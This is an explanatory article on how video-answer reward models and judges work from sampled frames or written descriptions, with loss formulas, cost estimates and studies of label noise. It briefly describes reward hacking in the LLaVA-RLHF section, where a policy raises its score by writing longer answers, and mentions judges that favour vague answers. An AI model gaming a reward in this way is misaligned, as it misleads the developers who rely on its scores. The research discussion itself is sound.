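# Reward models that judge answers about a video without seeing all of it

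## Why a model that judges video answers rarely sees the whole video

A vision-language model takes images or video frames together with text and produces text. Developers can train such a model to answer questions about video by using the choices of a second model, the judge, which picks the better of two answers to the same question. They then don't have to pay people to watch footage and compare answers. The method's weakness is that the judge almost never receives the whole video.

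A reward model might have to choose between two answers about an hour-long recording of an electrician replacing a socket. In one answer, she flips the breaker before opening the wall plate, and in the other, she works on a live circuit. The answers otherwise agree. In the recording, she flips the breaker during the eleventh minute, which takes about two seconds. The model receives 180 frames, one for every twenty seconds of footage, and none falls within those two seconds. It will still return a verdict, which may be right because electricians usually do cut the power, but which can't be based on what the recording shows.

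### The models and the pairs they learn from

The policy is the video-answering model in training. A judge is any model that scores an answer or picks the better of two. A reward model is a judge that developers have trained on preference pairs, and whose output they use to train another model or to select among its answers. A preference pair consists of a video, a question and two answers, with a label on the better one. The judge's view is whatever it receives of the video, which may be frames, text, audio, clips or a mixture. The deciding evidence is the moment or moments that settle which answer is better, here the two seconds at the breaker. A verdict is grounded if it rests on what the video shows.

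*VideoRewardBench* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists five uses for reward models: filtering bad examples out of training data, building preference pairs, supplying the reward in reinforcement learning, picking the best of several answers when a model is in use, and evaluating other models. It also sorts reward models by output. A discriminative model returns a single number for an answer, a generative one writes a critique and gives its verdict in words, and a semi-scalar one writes a critique and then a number. Researchers usually evaluate all three types by pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs on which the judge picks the answer labeled "better", where guessing gives 50%.

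To build a discriminative reward model, Wei, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Video Understanding Reward Modeling*, took a vision-language model and replaced the part that predicts the next word with a part that outputs one score, r. They trained it with the Bradley-Terry loss, named after a 1952 model of paired comparisons:

    L = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Here r_chosen is the score of the answer that the label favours, r_rejected is the score of the other answer, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The Bradley-Terry model treats σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) as the probability that the chosen answer wins the comparison, so the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigns to the correct label. Equal scores give a probability of one half and a loss of about 0.69. The loss drops to about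 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by 2 points and rises to about 2.13 if it trails by 2. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to both doesn't change it.

No term in this formula depends on whether the frames the model sees contain the evidence that decides between the answers. In the electrician's case, the model scores both answers with the same frames, none of which shows the breaker. Any gap between the two scores must then come from the wording of the answers or from what the model already treats as likely, but it lowers the loss as much as an equal gap based on the footage would.

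Developers can also skip the reward model and train the policy on the pairs directly, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward*, write the loss for video as follows:

    L = −E[ log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w | x, V) / π_ref(y_w | x, V) )
                 − β log( π_θ(y_l | x, V) / π_ref(y_l | x, V) ) ) ]

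V is the video, x is the question, y_w is the preferred answer and y_l is the rejected one. π_θ(y | x, V) is the probability that the policy, with adjustable weights θ, assigns to answer y, and π_ref is the same probability under a copy of the model frozen before this stage of training. E is the average over all pairs, and σ is again the logistic function. β sets how far the policy must move from the frozen copy to reduce the loss by a given amount (a small β allows large moves), and Zhang, Gui and colleagues set it to 0.1.

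This is the Bradley-Terry loss with the score r replaced by β times a log ratio, so an answer scores higher the more likely the policy is to write it compared with the frozen copy. At the start, both ratios equal 1 and the loss is 0.69. Training lowers the loss by making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

Both losses need a label. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the label comes from a model instead of a person, as in earlier methods. The policy writes several answers to a question, a judge scores or compares them, and training makes the policy more likely to write answers like the ones the judge preferred. The judgments can become preference pairs for DPO (which people often call RLAIF, though it isn't strictly reinforcement learning), or they can train a reward model that scores the policy's new answers during training.

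### How a video becomes input

Before a vision-language model processes a video, software extracts still frames from it. The usual method is uniform sampling, which takes frames at equal intervals regardless of the question. An encoder then turns each frame into a set number of tokens, the units in which a model handles its input. For text, Google equates one token with about four characters. The tokens for all the frames, the question and the answers must fit into the context window, which is the most input the model can accept at once.

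Models that judge video answers miss most of the footage mainly because they sample it at a low frame rate. Google's *Video understanding*, the developer documentation for its Gemini models, gives a default of one frame per second and warns that fast action may lose detail. Ordinary footage runs at 24 to 30 frames per second, so the default drops more than nine frames in ten. Even a judge with the whole video in its context therefore has only a sample of the frames. In Google's *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini*, Doshi and Lučić (2026) acknowledge that this rate can easily miss split-second changes and tight cuts.

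Resolution limits how much detail a model gets from each frame. According to Google Cloud's *Video understanding*, Gemini 3 models use 70 tokens per video frame by default and 280 at high resolution, while older Gemini models used 258, or 66 at low resolution. Google recommends the high setting only for dense text or small details. That advice suits most uses, but someone setting up a judge can't know beforehand whether two answers will differ over a number on a label.

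Gemini uses 32 tokens for each second of audio, or 115,200 an hour. A judge whose underlying model takes no audio gets speech only if somebody adds a transcript. Transcripts use far fewer tokens. An hour of talk at 150 words a minute is 9,000 words, or roughly 11,000 to 15,000 tokens at Google's rate of 60 to 80 words per hundred tokens. But transcripts leave out everything that nobody said aloud, such as a hand on a breaker.

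The context window limits how much video a model can take in. Google says a window of one million tokens can hold up to three hours of video at the default resolution, or one hour at high resolution. Google Cloud sets tighter limits for several models, at about 45 minutes of video with audio, and allows only about 25 minutes of silent video for a window of 128,000 tokens.

Reward models that researchers train themselves have far tighter input limits. Wei and colleagues sampled videos at two frames per second, at no more than 448 × 448 pixels, with at most 180 frames per video and 32,000 tokens in total. At that rate, 180 frames cover ninety seconds. Longer videos have to be sampled more sparsely. If the frames are spread evenly, an hour-long video gets one every twenty seconds, as in the electrician's case.

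### What an hour costs, and what training does to the bill

According to Google, each second of video takes about 100 tokens at Gemini's default resolution and about 300 at high resolution, including frames, audio and timestamps. The table multiplies those rates by 3,600 seconds and by Google Cloud's listed input prices for two models. Gemini 3.8 Flash costs $0.75 per million tokens until the end of 2026 and $1.50 afterwards. The larger Gemini 4 Argon costs $4.00 per million tokens from December 2026.

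| One hour of video | Input tokens | 3.8 Flash, to end of 2026 | 3.8 Flash, from 2027 | Argon, from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default resolution | about 360,000 | $0.27 | $0.54 | $1.44 |
| High resolution | about 1,080,000 | $0.81 | $1.62 | $4.32 |

Measured token use is close to the figure in the first row. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication that reviewed Google's published benchmark results, reports 397,600 tokens per query for one long-video test at a fixed frame rate.

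Training needs so many verdicts that even 27 cents each adds up. Zhang, Gui and colleagues had their policy write six answers to each of 20,000 questions, and a judge scored all 120,000. Their videos were mostly short clips. If each had been an hour long, and the judge had processed the full hour for every answer at Gemini's default settings, the input alone would have been 43 billion tokens, or $32,400 at the lower Flash price. Google Cloud halves the price for requests that can wait. It also charges a tenth of the usual price for input it has already stored, so storing each video once and reusing it for the other five answers would reduce the total to about $8,100, before storage charges.

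Zhang, Gui and colleagues instead gave their judge written descriptions of the videos and estimated that scoring cost under $20. That looks low, because at the price they quote, $20 buys about 13 million tokens, or about 111 per answer, which is very little for a question, a reference answer, a description and the answer being judged. The estimate also can't include the cost of writing the descriptions. Still, ten times as much would be small compared with the cost of using full videos, so a research group has a clear reason to choose text.

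Other features of training increase the number of times a judge has to read a video. Judges that compare two answers side by side tend to favour one because of the order they appear in, which is called position bias. Wei and colleagues counter this in their tests by taking the majority of as many as eight votes per pair. In reinforcement learning the policy keeps writing new answers, so nobody can collect all the verdicts beforehand. Training the reward model also takes a lot of computation. Wei and colleagues' discriminative model scores each answer separately and went through its data three times, so 35,000 video pairs meant 210,000 passes over a video and an answer. With a limit of 32,000 tokens per pass, that is at most 6.7 billion tokens, but with hour-long videos at Gemini's default rate it would be about 76 billion.

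Google now also offers an "agentic" mode, in which the model loads only the parts of a video it selects for the question. In Google's example, this cuts an hour-long lecture from about 1.08 million tokens to about 108,000 by leaving most of it out. A judge that works this way still sees only part of the video, although it chooses which part.

### Labelling and scoring are separate moments

The person or model that labels the better answer in a pair may see only part of the video, and so may the finished reward model when it later scores new answers. In some published systems the labeller sees more of the video than the reward model does, and in others the reward model sees more.

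Zhang, Gui and colleagues lost visual evidence at the labelling stage, because their judge, ChatGPT, received no frames. It received the question, a reference answer, the policy's answer and a description that GPT-4V had written from ten uniformly sampled frames. ChatGPT scored each answer from 1 to 5. For each question, the researchers paired an answer that scored 3 or more with one that scored lower. They dropped questions whose answers all fell on the same side of that threshold, which left about 17,000 pairs. If the ten frames missed an event, the description could not report it except by a lucky guess. The reference answer was not an independent check, because ChatGPT had generated it from the same description. DPO then trained the policy on the videos themselves, using preferences from a judge that had never seen them.

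Wei and colleagues, by contrast, started from questions with known answers, let two models attempt each one several times, and had a small text model compare every final answer with the key. A correct attempt became the chosen answer and an incorrect one the rejected answer. These labels don't depend on which frames a model saw. If the key is right, the electrician's pair would get the right label even if no model in the pipeline had processed the eleventh minute. But the reward model has to reproduce that label from at most 180 frames. When those frames lack the deciding evidence, it gets a correct label that nothing in its input explains.

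Tests of judges can have the same mismatch. For open-ended questions, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues asked three people to compare the answers and discarded pairs that ended in a tie or without a majority. For short factual questions, they took the labels from an answer key. The judges then had to predict those labels from sampled frames. A low score may therefore reflect poor judgement or missing frames, and it is impossible to determine which from pairwise accuracy alone.

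Wrong labels and missing frames need different fixes. Showing the reward model more frames when it scores an answer does not correct a wrong label, and the model can still miss part of the video even when the label is correct.

Developers have responded to the shortage of evidence in four ways. Some describe the full video in text, so that a language model can judge from the description. Others give the judge more frames and train it on video preference pairs so that it learns to use them. Others let the judge search a long video for clips relevant to the disputed point. And some construct pairs of answers for which they already know the better one, so that the label doesn't depend on a judge.

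## What can be judged from part of a video

When frames are evenly spaced, the chance that a judge has the deciding evidence in view is simple arithmetic. Suppose software takes N frames from a video of T seconds, and the deciding event lasts d seconds. The frames then lie T/N seconds apart. An event longer than that gap can't slip between two frames, and a shorter one that starts at a random moment overlaps a frame with probability d divided by the gap:

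    chance of catching the event ≈ min(1, N·d / T)

The probabilities in this paragraph come from a simplified model with evenly spaced frames, not from published results. Ten frames from a ten-minute video catch a three-second event 5% of the time, and 180 frames from an hour of video catch it 15% of the time. Those 180 frames have a 10% chance of catching the electrician's two seconds at the breaker. To be certain of catching a three-second event in an hour of video, a judge needs 1,200 frames. *PLAYLISTEVAL* (Islam and Song, 2026) gave judges 128 frames from collections of about 100 hours of video, which would catch a three-second event about 0.1% of the time.

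The events that decide an answer can be even shorter. For *Moment-Video*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 questions about brief events and timed the decisive moments for 300 of them. Of the 609 moments, 87.7% lasted a second or less. The researchers chose videos that had such brief events, so we can't use the figure to estimate how common these questions are elsewhere. But sampling one frame per second misses a half-second event half the time.

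The formula can be wrong in both directions. One frame of a throw may show a raised arm without showing where the ball went. But we can infer some events without a frame that shows them. If a lamp is off in one frame and lit in the next, it came on in between.

### From coverage to accuracy

A second formula, also only an illustration, connects the view to the verdict. Let h be the chance that the deciding evidence is in view, c the judge's accuracy when it is, and g its accuracy when it is not:

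    accuracy = h·c + (1 − h)·g

Suppose the frames a reward model sees contain the evidence it needs in 40% of cases (h = 0.4). If it judges correctly 95% of the time with the evidence (c = 0.95) and 50% of the time without it (g = 0.5), its overall accuracy is 0.38 + 0.30, or 68%. Extra frames that raise h to 0.6 would add 9 percentage points, while perfect reading of the evidence (c = 1) would add only 2.

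g is higher than 50% when the surrounding frames or the wording reveal the answer, and lower when the truth is unusual. For example, if the electrician had left the power on, a judge that relies on what electricians normally do would be wrong nearly every time.

*KFS-Bench* (Li, Ishida and colleagues, 2025) measured something close to c and g. Annotators marked the scenes needed to answer each of 888 questions from Video-MME, a four-option multiple-choice test on videos of up to about an hour. The model InternVL3-8B answered 53.8% correctly when given frames from none of the needed scenes, and 73.2% when its frames covered every needed scene and came only from those scenes. Guessing would give 25%. The model was answering questions rather than judging pairs, but the results suggest that g can be far above chance and c far below 100%.

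Their results also show where the formula is too simple. When the view covered every needed scene but four frames in five came from elsewhere in the video, accuracy was 66.9%, so the irrelevant frames lowered accuracy somewhat. Evidence can also be only partly in view. Of the 888 questions, 274 needed more than one scene, and those needed 3.4 on average. If a question needs three scenes and each has an independent 50% chance of being in view, the judge has all three only 12.5% of the time. In *Temporal Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) produce deliberately worse answers in two separate ways, from clips that omit all of the relevant frames and from clips that omit some of them.

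For very brief events, models seem to struggle mainly with interpreting the frames they receive. Liu and colleagues tested open-weight models at eight frames per second, and two annotators reviewed what each model had received. The annotators found enough evidence to answer 278 to 291 of 300 questions, depending on the model, but the models scored only 21.2% to 31.6% on those questions. One model, Qwen3.6-27B, did make some use of the evidence, since its accuracy fell from 30.7% to 15.7% when the researchers removed the frames of the decisive event.

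For very long video collections, failing to find the evidence is a bigger problem than misinterpreting it. Islam and Song inspected 100 pairs that their four strongest judges got wrong. In about 61% of cases, the search step never found the deciding evidence. In another 15%, it found the right 30-second chunk, but the frames taken from that chunk missed the moment. Faulty reasoning explained 16% and misread frames 6%. The sample contains only errors, so it leaves out pairs that judges got right by luck without seeing the evidence.

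### What each kind of claim needs

The chance that the sampled frames contain the evidence also depends on what the two answers disagree about. Disagreements about a lasting object are the easiest to settle. At one frame every twenty seconds, a ladder that leans against a wall for six minutes appears in about 18 frames, and one clear frame proves it was there. A brief event also needs only one good frame, or frames from before and after that show what changed, but most sparse samples won't include the event.

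Judging fine visual detail requires enough resolution as well as the right frames. The frame selector in *Evidence-Driven Dynamic Visual Selector for Efficient Long Video Understanding* (2026) raises the resolution to read a battery's model number, but takes more frames at lower resolution for a chameleon catching a butterfly. Higher resolution leaves fewer tokens for additional frames. It also doesn't help if the relevant frame is missing, which may be why allowing more tokens per frame improved accuracy by at most 1.3 points in Islam and Song's test while doubling the resources used.

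Order is harder to judge, because frames can prove that two things happened without showing which came first. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) built 579 sets of frames around this problem in *EvOrderBench*. In one recording, the first frames show a lamp off and a notebook closed, and the last frames show the lamp lit and the notebook open. Both actions took place, but no frame in between shows which came first. By their definition, frames establish an order only if they show that both actions occurred and that one ended before the other began.

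If both actions leave visible traces, the judge needs one frame from the interval between them, and the sampling formula applies with the length of that interval as d. If frames are sampled every twenty seconds, there is a 25% chance that one falls between two changes five seconds apart. If an action leaves no trace, such as lifting a cup and putting it back, the judge needs a frame that shows the action itself. In Feng and colleagues' sparser four-frame inputs, 87% of such handling actions lacked evidence that they had occurred, compared with 14% to 25% of actions in other classes.

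Counting events in a video requires seeing every one. *SVCBench* (2026), a test of counting in video, has 454 questions about events, with an average of 16.7 annotated events per question. If a partial view has an independent 90% chance of including each of 17 events, it has only a 17% chance of including them all. Such a view can still show that a count is too low, since five visible knocks rule out "he knocked four times", but it can't show that a count is too high, because the missing knocks may lie between frames. The frames must also be close enough together to distinguish one long event from two short ones.

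Counting remains difficult even with adequate sampling. *The Low Frequency Trap* (2026) had Gemini count how often a ball hit a wall. Raising the sampling rate from about one frame per second to four increased accuracy from 19.6% to 29.3%, but only low counts improved. In 28.3% of trials the model gave the right number but described the timing of the bounces poorly, so nearly all its correct answers came without a reliable list of events. *Diagnosing Long-Video Quantitative Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs via Enumeration and Counting* (2026) lists several ways GPT-4o fails on long videos, including counting mentions in the transcript instead of events on screen, and merging or splitting repeated appearances.

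A single frame can disprove a claim that something never happens in a video, but it can't prove one. For example, one frame of a man in the doorway refutes "he never returns". Suppose that the odds are even before the judge looks, and that if he did return, he was visible for three seconds of the hour. A sample of 180 frames would catch him 15% of the time, so not seeing him raises the probability that he never returned only from 50% to 54%. If the sample had a 95% chance of catching him, not seeing him would raise it to 95%. How much of the video the judge must see to confirm an absence therefore depends on how short the event could have been. If he could only have come back for a ten-minute conversation, a sparse sample of about thirty frames would be enough to show him.

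A causal claim combines several of these requirements. To support "The shelf fell because he leaned on it", the frames must show him leaning on the shelf and then the shelf falling, and they must cover enough of the video to rule out that somebody else pulled it down. Even then, the judgment that the lean caused the fall may depend on general knowledge about shelves.

Even with audio or a transcript, a judge can't always check a claim about speech from the words alone. To check which cable the electrician calls "the neutral", a judge needs her words and the picture from the same moment. Islam and Song designed their wrong answers to differ from the right ones only in visual details, but their judges were still less accurate without the transcript, because the narration gave context for what was on screen.

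### Letting the judge say "cannot tell"

A developer could keep only the pairs for which the judge had the deciding evidence. In the example with 68% accuracy, this keeps 40% of the pairs, and 95% of their labels are correct. Out of 1,000 pairs, it discards 600, of which 300 had correct labels and 300 had wrong ones. Labels that are right half the time carry no information, so the developer loses only the money spent on them. If g were 0.7, the discarded labels would carry some information, and the choice would be less obvious.

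The plan requires a judge that withholds an answer when its evidence is insufficient. Feng and colleagues tested this by telling models to name an order only if the frames established it and otherwise to answer "unclear". Of their 2,316 inputs, 1,127 did not establish the order. The best open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B with its reasoning mode on, withheld an answer on 83.3% of queries about those inputs. Ten of the twelve open-weight models without reasoning withheld an answer on fewer than half, while three closed models did so on 91% to 97%.

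Applying some of these rates to the example above, and assuming that no judge withholds when it does have the evidence, gives the following.

| Judge withholds when evidence is missing | Model with about this rate | Pairs kept | Correct labels among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | a judge forced to choose | 100% | 68% |
| 33% | Qwen3-VL-32B, no reasoning | 80% | 72% |
| 83% | Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning | 50% | 86% |
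| 97% | GPT-6.1 Sol | 42% | 93% |
| 100% | a perfect filter | 40% | 95% |

The assumption overestimates some models. Gemma 4 12B withheld judgment on 68.3% of queries with insufficient evidence, but also on 31.1% of those with sufficient evidence. A more explicit prompt raised the rate on queries with insufficient evidence to 94.5% but cut the model's accuracy on orderable inputs to 18.8%, so caution alone does not make a model a good judge.

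Models erred most often when the frames were relevant to the question but didn't settle it. They usually declined to answer when neither action was visible, but did so much less often when one was. Five of six models without reasoning still said which action came first in 69% to 100% of cases, even when they had correctly reported in a separate query that only one action was established. This is a problem for a judge because a partial view of a long video often shows the relevant people and place without settling the question.

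Both answers in a pair may also be wrong. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) removed the correct option from multiple-choice questions about video, and models overwhelmingly chose a plausible wrong one. Denser frame sampling made them worse at detecting that no option was correct. Prompting them to reason step by step restored part of this ability.

Filtering also changes the mix of pairs. With 180 frames from an hour of video, nearly every pair about a lasting object stays in the data, but only 15% of pairs about a three-second event do. The reward model gets clean labels but few examples of the claims that are hardest to check. It makes more sense to respond to "cannot tell" by adding evidence than by deleting the pair. When Feng and colleagues added the two frames that showed the order of events, models that had withheld judgment were about as accurate as they generally were on such inputs.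 Adding two frames without that evidence changed little.

### Random and systematic errors in the labels

Wrong labels do different amounts of damage depending on whether they follow a pattern. Suppose that one answer in every pair is truly better and that each label is wrong with probability ε, regardless of the pair. The Bradley-Terry loss is then lowest, on average, when σ(r_better − r_worse) = 1 − ε, which gives

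    r_better − r_worse = log( (1 − ε) / ε )

The gap is 2.94 when 5% of the labels are wrong and 0.85 when 30% are wrong. It stays positive as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, so the reward model still ranks the answers correctly. For the judge that is right 68% of the time, the gap is 0.75.

A smaller gap is harder to find in limited data. A common rule in learning theory is that the number of examples needed grows as 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the error rate. By that rule, 1,000 pairs with 32% errors are equivalent to about 130 clean pairs. The perfect filter discards 600 of the pairs, but the 400 it leaves, with 5% errors, are equivalent to 324 clean pairs, more than twice as many.

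Experiments broadly agree that training can tolerate random label errors, though it may need more data or produce a worse model. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found reward models fairly robust to randomly flipped labels on all the datasets it tested. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 simulated labels differed from their noise-free versions. The predicted relation between data and performance still held, though the paper suggests that more comparisons are needed for the noise to average out. DPO was less robust in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu trained a small language model on 19,852 comparisons and compared its answers with those of a model trained on unflipped labels. It won 45.9% of the time with 10% of labels flipped and 34.5% with 30% flipped, where 50% would mean equal quality.

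Missing frames cause systematic errors, which depend on how visible the evidence was and therefore on the kind of claim. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) assumes that annotators err mostly when two answers are close in quality, where a mistake matters little. A judge that hasn't seen the evidence can just as easily fail on answers that are far apart in quality, such as one describing a safe repair and one describing work on a live circuit.

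Suppose one answer in each pair says "he never returns" and the other says he comes back for three seconds. A judge that sees 180 frames from the hour picks "never" whenever no frame shows him. It is right in every pair where he stayed away but in only 15% of those where he came back, so for the pairs with a return, ε is 0.85 and the best-fitting gap is −1.73. A reward model trained on these labels would learn to prefer the false answer even when its own frames show the man. Overall accuracy can still be high. If 100 such pairs, half of them with a return, are mixed with 900 others that have 5% errors, about 91% of all labels are correct.

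Feng and colleagues found that when only one of two actions was visible, models often said it came first. The visible action had come first in 52.6% of inputs, but models that named an order put it first in 52% to 88% of cases, significantly more than half for eleven of the sixteen configurations. Labels from a judge with this bias would train a reward model to favour answers that put the visible action first. A judge that is missing frames might also favour vague answers, which make fewer claims that a frame could contradict. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models for text already prefer vague answers more than people do.

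More data doesn't average out errors that always go in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues this about human raters: a Bradley-Terry model would learn their shared biases as if they were real preferences. Luo and colleagues compared random and systematic label errors in simulations where they knew the true preference direction. With correct labels, the estimated direction was off by about 0.15 radians in both set-ups. Randomly flipping labels raised DPO's error to 0.383 radians, and flips tied to an irrelevant feature raised it to 0.591. A correction based on the overall error rate left both figures almost unchanged.

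The paper's own method gives less weight to labels that contradict the trained model's predictions. When the flipped labels depended on a feature, it reduced the error only from 0.591 to 0.566. This kind of filter can't catch a mistake the model has already learned, because the model's prediction then matches the wrong label.

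## The case for judging from a written account of the video

A developer can have a model go through an hour of video once, clip by clip, and write down what happens. For each verdict, the judge then reads this description instead of looking at 180 frames from the video. The text covers the whole timeline and takes little compute to process, and a language model is probably better at comparing two answers using a page of prose than using a row of small pictures.

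In the electrician's video, a captioning model that gets one frame per second will receive at least one frame of the two-second action at the breaker. The written account will include the action if the captioner recognises it and writes it down. Even if that happens for only 30% of such events, it is three times the 10% that a judge would be shown with 180 evenly spaced frames.

A description also makes repeated judging cheaper. At a hundred words for every twenty seconds, the description of an hour-long video has 18,000 words, or 22,500 to 30,000 tokens at Google's words-to-tokens ratio, compared with 360,000 tokens for the video. Scoring six answers to each of three questions takes eighteen passes. Eighteen passes over the full video cost $4.86 of input at the 2026 price of Gemini 3.8 Flash. One pass over the video to write the description and eighteen over the description cost $0.57 to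 $0.68, plus the charge for the written output. Google's discount for stored input removes most of this advantage, since eighteen passes over a stored video cost about $0.73 plus storage. Price was a stronger argument in 2024, when GPT-4V cost $30 per million tokens and ChatGPT $1.50, according to Zhang, Gui and colleagues.

### Captions for a reward model that judged images

An early version of the idea dealt with still images. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train LLaVA-RLHF, a model that answers questions about pictures. They paid $3,000 for 10,000 comparisons in which crowdworkers picked the answer with fewer hallucinations (claims the picture doesn't support).

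Their reward model began as a copy of the kind of model they wanted to correct, and it sometimes failed to detect hallucinations. That can lead to reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score from the reward model without writing answers that people would prefer.

Sun and colleagues responded by giving the reward model text about the picture, both when it was trained on the preferences and when it scored new answers. For most questions, the text was five human-written captions from COCO, a large set of captioned photographs. For questions from A-OKVQA, a multiple-choice test, it was three human-written explanations of the answer. If an answer mentioned a dog and none of the five captions did, the reward model could use the captions as evidence that the picture had no dog.

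The table compares three versions of the 7-billion-parameter policy. LLaVA-Bench measures general answer quality, and MMHal-Bench has 96 questions designed to provoke hallucinations. Higher scores are better on both.

| Training | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| RLHF, reward model without captions | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| RLHF, reward model with captions | 94.1 | 2.1 |

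Without captions, training improved the general rating but left hallucination unchanged. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the policy learning to write longer answers, which the reward model scored higher.

The captions may not explain all of the rise to 2.1. The full method also penalised long answers, as well as wrong choices on questions with a known answer. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that short or evasive answers can score well on MMHal-Bench, so the length penalty could account for part of the gain.

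The grading method for MMHal-Bench is better evidence for judging from text. GPT-4 graded the answers without seeing the pictures, using a list of the objects in each picture and a thorough answer written by a person. When it judged whether answers from two models contained hallucinations, it agreed with human judges 94% of the time. But the conditions were favourable, because each question was about a single picture and already had a human-written answer. Nobody has written such answers for every question a policy might get about an hour of footage.

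### A narrative written by the model that it will train

Few videos come with detailed human captions, so Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2024) had a model write captions for VLM-RLAIF, their method in *Tuning Large Multimodal Models for Videos using Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*.

1. The researchers fine-tune a vision-language model on about 327,000 examples of questions and answers. It receives 50 evenly spaced frames from each video.
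2. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to a question about a video.
3. The researchers cut the video into clips of up to 20 frames. The same model describes each clip in detail, and they join the descriptions in order into one text, the narrative.
4. The model now acts as judge. It receives the video, the question, both answers and the narrative, then picks an answer and explains its choice.
5. A 13-billion-parameter reward model learns from 40,000 of these choices with the Bradley-Terry loss.
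6. The reward model scores new answers from a 7-billion-parameter policy. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely while limiting how far each update can move the policy.

Ahn and colleagues call steps 3 to 5 context-aware reward modelling. They argue that the judge needs the narrative to describe changes over time in words, because the judge's visual encoder derives from one built for still images and represents those changes poorly.

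The clips may not have added any footage. Fifty frames split into clips of at most twenty frames make three clips, the same number as in the best setting. If those clips came from the same fifty frames, the judge received only a more detailed description of the footage it already had.

Ahn and colleagues tested the narrative by training the policy with and without it and comparing the results on a benchmark that rates answers on five criteria, each out of 5. The table shows three of the criteria.

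| Training | Correctness | Temporal understanding | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 2.79 | 2.28 | 2.49 |
| RLAIF, no narrative | 3.26 | 2.78 | 3.14 |
| RLAIF, narrative from one clip | 3.44 | 2.97 | 3.36 |
| RLAIF, narrative from three clips | 3.63 | 3.23 | 3.32 |

More than half the gain in correctness, 0.47 of 0.84 points, came from AI feedback without a narrative. Describing the video as a single clip added 0.18, and describing it in three parts added another 0.19. Splitting it into three improved temporal understanding the most, as we'd expect if the narrative helps the judge follow events in order. Consistency, which measures whether the policy gives the same answer to differently worded questions, fell slightly.

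The improvement from a single clip is the surprising one, because the judge already had the video and the same model wrote the description. Describing the video first may work like writing out reasoning before an answer, since the model has to produce its account of the video before it reads two persuasive answers.

These ratings measure the finished policy, so they show only indirectly whether the labels improved. *ISR-DPO* (2024) compared labels with human choices for a related method, in which a model judges its own answers over several rounds with added visual context. The judge agreed with people 75.0% of the time with the added context and 59.0% without it. The judge with context also chose shorter answers, which suggests that a judge favors longer answers when it lacks evidence.

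### Whether the reward model sees the narrative

VLM-RLAIF seems to give the narrative to the judge but not to the reward model. In Ahn and colleagues' diagram, the reward model learns from the video, the question, the two answers and the judge's choice. Their scoring prompt lists criteria for whether an answer is accurate, helpful, natural and concise, but has no slot for a narrative. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, supplied their captions at both stages.

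*Oracle-RLAIF* (Shi, Glatt and colleagues, 2025) describes the method differently, listing the narrative among the reward model's training inputs. Shi and colleagues worked with the released code and reward model, which may differ from the version in the diagram.

If the diagram is right, the narrative can improve the labels, but the reward model has to reproduce them without the narrative. Similarly, Wei and colleagues' reward model had to reproduce labels that came from an answer key.

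### A verdict that repeats the narrative

Ahn and colleagues print one of the judge's verdicts in full. The judge compares two answers to a request for a detailed description of a video of a man lifting weights. In the first answer, he lifts 90 kg, struggles with 95 kg, fails at 100 kg and walks away in frustration. In the second, he works up to 101 kg and looks confident. According to the narrative, he starts at 90 kg, goes up to 101 kg and gets the weight over his head every time. The judge picks the second answer. The judge's explanation repeats the narrative almost word for word, then adds that the video doesn't show him struggling.

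Ahn and colleagues mark the verdict as correct. But everything in the explanation about the lifts is also in the narrative, so we can't tell whether the judge used the frames. If the man had dropped the bar at 101 kg and the captioner had missed it, the judge could have given the same explanation, including the claim about what the video doesn't show.

The narrative isn't an independent check either, because the same model wrote it and both answers. Suppose the answers contradict each other on one fact, and the model describes that fact correctly with probability p each time it writes about the video. A judge that always sides with the narrative is right with probability p. If the model reads the plates on the bar correctly 70% of the time, 70% of the labels are correct, and training makes the policy more reliable. At 30%, 70% of the labels are wrong, and training makes the policy's usual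 mistake more common. The method thus strengthens whatever the model already tends to write. Shorter clips help to the extent that they raise p.

### Judging without any frames

Zhang, Gui and colleagues doubted that a fine-tuned video model could check facts well enough to supervise itself. Their method, LLaVA-Hound, uses two stronger models instead. GPT-4V writes a description of each video, and ChatGPT scores answers from that description without seeing any frames.

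The descriptions had uses besides judging, so their cost was spread over several stages of training. GPT-4V wrote 900,000 of them, and the researchers first trained their model to write such descriptions itself. ChatGPT then turned 80,000 of the descriptions into 240,000 questions with answers for fine-tuning. The descriptions served as evidence for the judge only after these two stages.

DPO raised average accuracy on three existing tests of video question answering from 62.65% to 70.75%, a gain of 8.1 points. ChatGPT also graded these tests, and changing the version could shift scores more than DPO did. Before DPO, the fine-tuned model averaged 62.65% with one version as grader and 74.83% with another. DPO still raised the average by 7.2 to 9.9 points under each of the three versions tried.

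These scores come from 7-billion-parameter models of early 2024 and are now outdated, so they matter here only as a comparison of the same model before and after training. They don't show that the policy hallucinated less. The reference answers in the three tests are single words, which Zhang, Gui and colleagues consider too little for detecting hallucinations in longer answers.

They therefore built a second benchmark with longer answers, but its design favours their method. ChatGPT wrote the questions from GPT-4V's captions and graded the answers against those captions, and the same version of ChatGPT had labelled the training pairs. On videos from the same sources as the training data, DPO raised accuracy by 8.8 to 10 points. These gains are weaker evidence than the 8.1 points, because a policy trained on one model's labels should score higher when the same model grades the test.

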